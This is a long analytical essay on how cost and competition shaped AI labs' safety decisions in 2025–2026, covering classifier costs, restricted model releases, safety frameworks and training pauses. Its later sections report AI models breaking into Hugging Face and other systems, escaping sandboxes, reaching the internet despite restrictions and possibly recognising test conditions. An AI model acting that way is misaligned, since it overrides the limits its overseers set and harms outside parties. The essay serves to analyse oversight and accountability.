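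Kahn doesn't report how other teams' requests fared, so the refusals don't by themselves show that OpenAI valued safety research less than other research. If managers rejected most requests from every team, they treated Superalignment like the others, even though the company had publicly promised it better treatment.

His sources also disagree about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. According to these sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough political influence to win the team its share. French-Owen, who joined as the team was breaking up, thought political skill mattered less at OpenAI than elsewhere. That may have been true of product ideas, but it is hard to reconcile with this account of how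 the company allocated chips.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. Some of the chips that Superalignment didn't get may therefore have gone to other safety work. The refusals probably changed what the team studied, and most insider accounts don't establish even that much. Nobody can say whether the refusals made any released model less safe, because the team was working on systems that didn't exist yet.

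### What a safeguard adds to each answer

Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content and block it. A classifier costs the company money every time somebody uses the model, unlike a research project, which is a one-time expense.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) described a prototype that used a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests, then an improved version with "moderate additional compute costs". *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that the first generation added 23.7% to computing use. The replacement, which Anthropic described in January 2026, adds about 1%.

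For every $1 million a company spends on running a model, the 2025 classifiers would therefore add $237,000 and the 2026 ones about $10,000. If customers pay $1.2 million for that usage, the company makes $200,000 without classifiers, loses $37,000 with the 2025 version, and makes about $190,000 with the 2026 version. It could raise its prices to cover the more expensive safeguard, but a rival that used no safeguard wouldn't have to.

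The new version uses less computing power because it doesn't examine every conversation as closely. Anthropic first tried a classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together, which worked better but needed 50% more computing power. Its engineers then added an initial check that needs little computing power because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Only exchanges that this check finds suspicious go to the classifier.

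Suppose a first check adds 0.5% to the computing needed for an exchange and passes 2% of exchanges to a second check, which adds 25%. The 25% is roughly what Anthropic found when it used a small Claude model to filter a larger one. Together, the two checks add 0.5% plus 2% of 25%, or 1% on average.

The new classifiers also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, about 500 per million compared with about 3,800 for the old ones. Anthropic estimated the 1% extra computing for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, so the percentage may differ for other models.

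*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, says that the first generation's computing cost and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of that system. This is unusually direct evidence that cost can restrict the use of a safeguard, although the paper presents a cheaper replacement, which is a reason to stress the old system's drawbacks. It also doesn't separate the effect of cost from that of refusals. But a recent failure can make a company more willing to accept a high cost. OpenAI accepted the estimated 20% cost of its extended monitoring after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

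Anthropic's biology classifiers long blocked only a narrow range of requests related to weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry, saying the new model was more dangerous. Cheaper classifiers may have made the extension easier, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason.

These costs also make safety's share of a lab's computing power a poor measure of its priorities. The 2025 classifiers would add $237,000 to every $1 million spent on running the model, or 19% of the total. The 2026 version would account for about 1%. A company that switched to the newer version would report much lower safety spending even though its users were better protected.

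The share also depends on what a company counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it is also part of making the product. Anthropic reportedly reserves a minimum of computing power for developing models and divides the rest at daily meetings according to expected returns. That minimum protects safety research only if the company counts the research as model development. It would be more useful than the share to know how often managers refuse chips to safety teams and to other teams, and which experiments each team then drops.

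### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave access only to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure. Members of the restricted programme, called Project Glasswing, could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

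There is good evidence that the danger was real. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei told Emily Chang that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in May that about six months earlier Anthropic had detected the first attempts by Chinese state-linked hackers to use Claude against American technology companies. But the danger may not have been Anthropic's only reason for holding the model back.

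Within days of the announcement, OpenAI sent its investors a memo citing a suggestion by Ben Thompson, an outside technology analyst, that a shortage of computing power may also have affected Anthropic's decision. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, compared with its own 1.9. In the memo, OpenAI also defended its heavy spending on data centres to the investors who had helped pay for it. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement about a new chip deal.

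The shortage was public knowledge. Ghaffary notes that Anthropic had struggled for months to keep its services online. Amodei told Chang that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 over a year. He denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing power "by any reasonable standard", and said it could get more within a month or two. Both claims may be true, but Anthropic was still short of computing power in April 2026.

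Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos, and the White House objected. According to The Edge Singapore, officials worried that Anthropic couldn't serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names the presidential adviser David Sacks among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

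Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying "Compute is not a constraint" in reply to a point about giving 70 more organisations access to Mythos. A company can have enough chips to serve 120 organisations but far too few to serve the general public, so the denial doesn't settle why Anthropic withheld Mythos from everyone else in April.

The two explanations predict different things, some of which outsiders can check.

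| Evidence | If cyber risk decided it | If a shortage of chips decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans written before 7 April | Staff recommend a restricted release even with enough chips | Staff plan a public release until the capacity forecast falls short |
| Choice of early users | Organisations that can fix important software | Customers who will pay most, in any industry |
| More chips, or a cheaper model | Access stays restricted until safeguards are ready | Access widens immediately |
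| Two versions that cost the same to run | The less protected version stays restricted | Both become equally available |

Only Anthropic can disclose its plans. Its choice of early users fits the cyber explanation fairly well. SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic’s “The Briefing”* reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to defenders, so it wasn't simply selling scarce capacity to the highest bidder. But $100 million was only about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic reported that month, so the credits show only that it had a little capacity to give away. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, as well as a security one, to favour Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they supply it with computing power.

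The best comparison came on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model at the same price, which is less than half that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with cyber safeguards in place, but gave Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted, only to Glasswing partners. The risk of cyberattacks, unlike the cost of running the model, can explain why Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5.

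Anthropic was also rationing chips that day. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, they would have to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. Customers who already paid by usage got full access immediately. Anthropic considered the model safe to sell but didn't have enough chips to offer it to everyone at a flat rate, so it charged by usage. It could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April, at a higher price, which is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of chips alone kept Mythos from the public.

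This evidence isn't conclusive, because by June the model had become cheaper and its safeguards had also improved. But a company worried only about chips would have had less reason to prepare those safeguards. IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* reports that Anthropic first put new cyber protections on Claude Opus 4.7 and said it would test them on less capable models before releasing Mythos-class models more widely.

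A chip shortage could also have made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, but the size of the loss depends on how its chips were used instead. Suppose an hour of chip time earns $10 running older models and $14 running Mythos. Withholding Mythos would cost $4 an hour during a shortage, when the chips would be busy running older models, but $14 an hour if they would sit idle. The shortage would have reduced the loss even if managers withheld Mythos only because they were worried about cyberattacks.

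Restricting the model was unlikely to keep its abilities out of other hands for long. At a finance industry event in New York in May, Amodei estimated that other American labs were one to three months behind Mythos and Chinese labs six to 12 months behind, while tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities remained unpatched. If those estimates are right, the restriction mostly gave defenders a few more months. The cyber explanation is the better supported of the two, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic withheld a dangerous model when it had plenty of chips.

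### The closure of Sora

OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, in March 2026, the same week it shelved adult mode. Generating video takes far more computing power than generating text, and realistic video can put real people in scenes that never happened. Closing the app would therefore free chips and remove a source of harm, so OpenAI would have had a reason to close it even if nobody there had worried about fake videos.

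The reported push from investors towards business products fits the cost explanation better than the safety one. Adult mode is more informative about caution, because erotic text should cost little more to generate than any other text. For Sora, the most useful figures would be the computing cost of an average video and the revenue it brought in. If revenue covered the computing cost, OpenAI must have had some other reason to close the app, such as risk or a change of strategy. The closure is very little evidence of caution if Sora was losing money on every video.

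## Comparing consumer-focused and business-focused companies

Two days after Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, Dario Amodei told The New York Times' DealBook Summit that at Anthropic "we don't have to do any code reds". According to The Information, he said the reason was Anthropic's customers. The company sells mainly to businesses, so it has less reason to fear losing public favour each time a rival releases a model.

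In an interview published the day before, Amodei applied the same argument to safety. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Amodei thinks consumer-focused companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. His examples were "AI slop" and "AI girlfriends". He didn't object to such products in principle, but he wasn't sure that "the incentives point toward the good way".

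The argument is strongest for harms such as flattery and dependence. A consumer-focused lab can gain from a user who spends every evening talking to a chatbot, whether or not the conversations help that person. A business customer that pays by usage wants its work done with as little usage as possible, so a chatbot that prolongs conversations raises its bill. A business-focused lab could probably have decided not to release HH, OpenAI's sycophantic update, without losing much revenue.

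### What business buyers pay for

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website takes the blame if the chatbot insults a customer or reveals someone's balance. The bank can test several models before it buys one, and its contract may be large enough that the lab listens to its complaints. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that his company's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want to know whether the model does what they asked.

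But a model can do exactly what a customer asked and still harm somebody else. If another Claude user gets help with a biological weapon, a bank that uses Claude isn't liable and has no more to lose than anyone else. The bank would never notice the protection it gets from a safeguard against this, but it would face higher prices and have some harmless requests refused. At the error rate of Anthropic's first classifiers, a customer sending 10 million harmless requests a month would have about 38,000 of them refused.

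Some business customers want fewer safeguards. Selling to organisations exposed Anthropic to this pressure from the Pentagon, but the company kept its limits for reasons other than the customer's wishes and lost its contract.

Business buyers also switch suppliers. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some features of its Copilot assistant to Claude after finding it better at spreadsheets and presentations. The design company Figma uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gained from these decisions, but it could lose the same customers to a better model. In autumn 2025, new models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some coding tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November and regained the lead in most rankings. There is no sign that it cut any of its own testing to do so, but because its customers compare models this closely, Anthropic must watch its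 rivals' launches almost as anxiously as OpenAI does.

### Customers and safety scores

The best figures for comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's business sales come from data they showed investors in summer 2025. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion from its API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion. OpenAI therefore sold almost as much to these customers as Anthropic did, and it also had a very large consumer business. If demanding business buyers were enough to make a lab careful, they should have had nearly the same effect on both. Amodei's argument is more plausible as a claim that consumer revenue makes a lab less careful.

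Those figures are more than a year old, and they leave out business subscriptions. At Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, AI models are part of much larger businesses, so total revenue is a poor guide to who pays for the models. The table below therefore describes each company's main customers without giving percentages.

It also shows two independent safety assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The overall score gives equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which is one reason even the best scores are low.

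Three of the criteria concern risk culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether staff consider risk in their daily work, and whether staff can report problems safely. Together they make up only 2.5% of the overall score.

The other assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies in six areas, including current harms and governance. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and publishes the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies using public data and information from the companies themselves. The index uses the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The numerical scores in the table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+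 in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Main customers for its AI | Framework score | Risk-culture score | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses and developers | 34% | 63% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Individuals, with large business sales | 33% | 20% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | Individuals, paid for by advertisers | 21% | 3% | Fourth of nine |
| Google DeepMind | Individuals, advertisers and businesses | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) |
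| Microsoft | Mostly businesses | 18% | 32% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Mostly businesses | 18% | 17% | Not graded |
| xAI | Mostly individuals | 16% | 58% | F |
| NVIDIA | Businesses, mainly buying chips | 16% | 37% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Businesses | 8% | 7% | Not graded |
| Mistral | Mostly businesses | No framework | No framework | F |

Both assessments depend heavily on what companies publish. xAI has the second-highest risk-culture score of all 12 companies, although one former employee said safety there was dead. It earned the score with statements in its framework, including a promise to protect whistleblowers and a suggestion that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. xAI also promised in the framework to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a system card.

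The Safety Index considers more than frameworks, and its F for xAI fits the insider accounts better. But xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so it's hard to separate poor safety from poor communication. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the assessment didn't suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. The index may also underrate consumer-focused companies, because their failures appear in screenshots and news reports, while a business customer may settle a complaint in private.

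### Do business-focused companies do better?

Anthropic comes first in both assessments, which fits Amodei's argument, but the other business-focused companies' scores don't fit it. Microsoft and Amazon have lower framework scores than OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and Cohere has the lowest of the 12 companies.

A simple test is to pair each of the five business-focused companies in the framework study with each of the four consumer-focused ones, counting Google as consumer-focused. Of the 20 pairs, the business-focused company has a lower framework score in 13, the same score in one, and a higher score in six. Anthropic is the business-focused company in four of those six.

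On risk culture, the business-focused company scores higher in 13 of the 20 pairs. That looks better for Amodei's argument, but randomly assigned labels would produce a result at least this good 28% of the time. Microsoft's score also comes almost entirely from its channels for reporting concerns, which a large, old company would probably have regardless of who its customers were.

The detailed scores are more revealing than the totals. The next table gives simple averages for the same nine companies.

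| What the framework covers | Five business-focused companies | Four consumer-focused companies |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19% | 23% |
| Risk culture | 31% | 23% |
| Security against theft of the model | 42% | 19% |
| Measures against losing control of a model | 7% | 15% |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 25% | 40% |

Business-focused companies did much better on security, where Amazon scored 74% and Microsoft 49%. Companies that rent out computing services need good security to win customers. Business-focused companies did worse on preventing a loss of control, which would harm everyone but which no single customer has much reason to pay to prevent. These results are consistent with business buyers rewarding companies for protecting them but not for protecting strangers. With so many criteria to choose from, though, a few contrasting averages could easily be a coincidence.

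Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere arguably also shouldn't be counted, because their own models have been less capable than the leading ones and they may have had less reason to write a detailed framework. Leaving them out, along with NVIDIA, reduces the comparison to Anthropic against OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If the type of customer made no difference and the order were random, Anthropic would come first one time in five. Its lead over OpenAI in the framework study is one percentage point.

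The two companies also differ little in tests of how their models behave. Models from both did best in Petrova and Burden's experiment with harmful sales instructions.

### What Anthropic's founders already believed

Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals because of who started it. Kahn reports that its founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. That disagreement began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first mass consumer product, when it was selling access to its models to other companies.

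Anthropic's founders were also concerned about safety before they had customers. Amodei recalls that when they started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". He says the company later discovered "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses wanted. If so, caution helped attract business customers, and the two would be correlated even if the customers had no effect on safety. The founders' beliefs may also have influenced which customers they sought, since people who distrust attention-driven products have a reason to sell something else.

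OpenAI's history partly supports the other side. Its founders also wanted AI to benefit humanity, and several former employees say that its priorities shifted as its products grew. But their accounts describe a general shift towards commerce, which a successful business product might also have caused.

Anthropic's caution has also become part of its marketing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, notes that the company ran a Super Bowl commercial criticising the advertisements in ChatGPT. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to keep advertisements out of its products, which might remain even if its founders left. It also has a reason to protect its reputation for safety, which it put at risk later that month.

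### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have the required safeguards ready before a model reached the next danger threshold.

Anthropic (2026) says it developed its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons to comply with this policy. If so, a written rule led the company to build a safeguard that customers had little reason to ask for.

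The promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces across versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

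Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, drops the promise. Anthropic still commits to the safeguards it already has, whatever its rivals do. Some stronger measures, such as security that could keep out state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Instead of starting from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, Anthropic now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

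If its rivals were careless, Anthropic could end up releasing a dangerous model under either version. But under the old version it would have had to invoke an emergency exception, which would have been embarrassing and might have alarmed the public. Under the new one it has to publish its reasoning in a Risk Report, due every three to six months, that covers its public models and some that it uses only internally. If part of its reasoning is that competitors' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic will also publicly grade itself on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it doesn't have to meet them.

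The framework study scored the previous version, 2.2, and gave it 50% for its policy on halting development. If the researchers gave version 3.0 zero on that criterion and kept all other scores the same, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 1.6 percentage points, to slightly below OpenAI's. Anthropic might regain some of those points through the new reports.

### The case for dropping it, and the case against

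Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low. An extensive laboratory trial didn't prove that the risk was high either, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

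Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also worried that the old policy distorted judgement inside the company. Suppose tests leave a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the required safeguard would take two years to build. The company may have to stop work for two years if staff declare that the model has crossed it, but can continue if they decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough. Even honest people may start to find the evidence weak because they want work to continue, and Silicon Valley Bank's risk department gave in to a similar temptation.

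His solution is to reduce the consequences of admitting danger. This may well produce franker reports, but it does so by removing what made the admission matter. In arguing this, he also concedes that commercial costs can distort estimates of risk at a lab that sells mainly to businesses.

Williams and Freund object that a report that describes an unacceptable risk but defends the release won't get the same reaction as a pause. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is required only when the models are extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. Williams and Freund suggest promises Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as requiring board approval before it deploys its most capable models or employing a minimum number of safety staff. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem,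 Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Other critics argue that a company hasn't really promised anything if it can rewrite the promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher capability levels, so nobody will know whether it would have paused under the old rules.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a good defence of telling the truth in 2026, but it doesn't excuse letting people, including any who joined Anthropic because of the promise, rely on it for more than two years.

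The company cites its rivals in most of these official reasons and never mentions customers. The other leading labs have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Safety Index reviewers found weaker or abandoned pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind's current framework, like OpenAI's, lets the company consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. These four companies have very different customers, so the competition they share explains the retreat better than their customers do.

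The framework study found that Anthropic explained its change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. xAI, for instance, had committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards, but six months later it said only that it "may" give them access to unredacted documents.

### Pressure from a growth curve

A week before version 3.0 came out, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported an interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Amodei also said that the company made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than others, and that it was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold each year.

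Growth at that rate makes any delay expensive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then $14 billion, so another year of tenfold growth would take it to $140 billion. If growth stopped for three months and then resumed at the same rate, revenue would reach only about $79 billion by the end of that year. Holding back one model would cost less than this, because customers would keep using the older ones. The calculation is the same whether the revenue comes from businesses or consumers.

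Anthropic was also raising money from investors who expect a return, and it has since signed contracts for computing power that it mostly can't cancel. Amodei's remark about code reds is therefore believable as a description of the kind of emergencies Anthropic has. It needs to worry if programmers find a better model or if a safeguard interrupts too much of their work, but not if people spend less time chatting with Claude this month.

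Customer mix probably matters most for decisions about how a chatbot treats its users, such as whether it flatters them, shows them ads or offers erotic conversation. Meta's permissive rules for its chatbots and OpenAI's return to user signals fit that pattern. There is much less reason to think customer mix affects how long a lab tests a model for dangerous capabilities, or whether the lab would stop training one.

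A lab that changed its customers while keeping its leaders would be a better test than any comparison between labs, and OpenAI comes closest to this. In March 2026, while investors were urging it towards business products, it shelved adult mode and closed Sora, as one would expect from Amodei's argument. But it had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT only weeks earlier, so its incentives were shifting towards both businesses and consumers.

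## Pauses and cancelled releases in 2026

In 2026, three frontier labs said they had stopped or delayed work they would normally have rushed to finish. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled its GPT-6.1 Astra model, Anthropic halted some training and testing, and Meta held back its Muse product. These decisions could show that companies sometimes put safety before profit, since a company that never did so would give up time and revenue only when caution was profitable.

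The pauses and cancelled releases show this only if being careful cost the company more than it saved. A lab whose models have just broken into another firm's computers can expect to lose customers or face lawsuits if it happens again. In the earlier example of two labs sharing a market, such an incident raises both the risk managers expect and F, the cost of a failure, so longer testing may become the profitable choice.

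Some invented numbers show how much this matters. An outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to have cautious managers or managers who care only about profit. After a worrying discovery, cautious managers would pause 80% of the time and profit-minded managers 20% of the time, so a pause should make the outsider 80% sure that the managers are cautious. But if newspapers have already reported the discovery, profit-minded managers might pause 60% of the time to reassure customers. If cautious managers still pause 80% of the time, a pause should then make the outsider only 57% sure.

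### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

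OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret, because the victims were other organisations. But it learned about Astra's abilities from its own tests, and Astra had played no part in the break-in.

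On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which suggests the administration had not demanded the delay. OpenAI therefore applied a written rule before the model had harmed anyone. But the break-in was already public, and OpenAI might have interpreted the same test results less strictly under less public scrutiny.

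Staff may also have pushed for caution. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The article also raises the possibility that a temporary pause wouldn't be enough.

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. The company hadn't announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how late the launch was. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) takes its title from the closing words of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the press briefing.

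OpenAI's new monitoring may cost the company more than the 14-day pause did. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a task needs, the extra computing for a year of work could run the same work unmonitored for 73 days. The comparison with the pause is rough, because chips can do other work during a pause. But OpenAI has to keep paying for monitoring after public attention fades, so the monitoring is better evidence of caution than a two-week pause in some kinds of training.

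It is less clear that Astra was safe enough when the delay ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got nearly the opposite result. In its simulations, Astra completed unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain 29.2% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Both sets of tests ran without the normal cyber safeguards, and the institute warned that Astra may sometimes have realised the attacks weren't real. Still, a company that judges its model mainly by tests based on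 its last accident may miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Anthropic's unannounced pause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the background to the company's pauses. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. On 4 August, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

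On 14 August Anthropic said that labs wouldn't need to pause their most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast with OpenAI "a bit of a script flip". Anthropic had been the company that publicly promised to pause, but it dropped that promise in February.

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the announcement.

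If the training pause began soon after the July incidents, it was probably under way when Anthropic said that a pause wasn't required. The company could defend both the pause and the statement, because it had stopped using some environments but hadn't stopped work on a whole model. Anthropic got no public credit for the pause at the time, so publicity is a poor explanation for it, though a better one for the disclosure, which came after OpenAI had announced its own pause.

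Halting outside evaluations prevents another escape during a badly configured test, but it also stops outsiders from finding faults in a model before release. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* noted that Anthropic hadn't said when these evaluations would restart. They have since resumed, according to the headline of Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

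Anthropic may have given up more by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the move alongside the pauses, but Gizmodo says it began in early April, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, almost four months before the company reported the incidents. Some of this work was also in Anthropic's commercial interest, since customers pay for a reliable service and Anthropic had been struggling to provide one.

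Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Those checks therefore couldn't have prompted an earlier pause, whatever its managers' priorities. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, interprets the training pause as a reaction to discovering what the models were learning in the riskier environments. It also reports that METR was to review the incidents independently.

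### Meta's delay of Muse

Mark Zuckerberg said on 15 September that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as a personal agent. Zuckerberg didn't give dates or mention an incident. Axios reported in August that Meta, too, had seen models escape from sandboxes (isolated test environments) during internal tests, but no public information connects those escapes with the delay.

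If "several months" is accurate, Meta's delay was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. But the only source for the claim is Zuckerberg, who made it to support an argument. A few days earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg replied that each lab could act on its own, as Meta had done without asking others to go first.

He also said that labs have selfish reasons to be careful, because people won't use agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. If he is right about Muse, the delay was good for Meta's business, which would be evidence that the market rewards safety in personal agents but little evidence of what Meta does when safety and profit conflict.

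### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet despite restrictions meant to keep it offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI had restarted its largest run 23 days before the incident.

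The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more simulated attacks on its defences, according to conditions quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, so earlier publicity about it can't have forced the pause. But the company was also facing bad publicity about agents that had probed government websites, and KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, gives that as the cause.

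Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's own count of 11 days, which starts on the day of the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work stopped for less than 11 days. The company also planned a new run instead of resuming training of the affected model, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It therefore lost time and some of the computing it had already paid for.

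The 11-day pause produced useful results, which suggests it wasn't only for appearances. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research systems, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming, and it cut off live internet access during frontier training.

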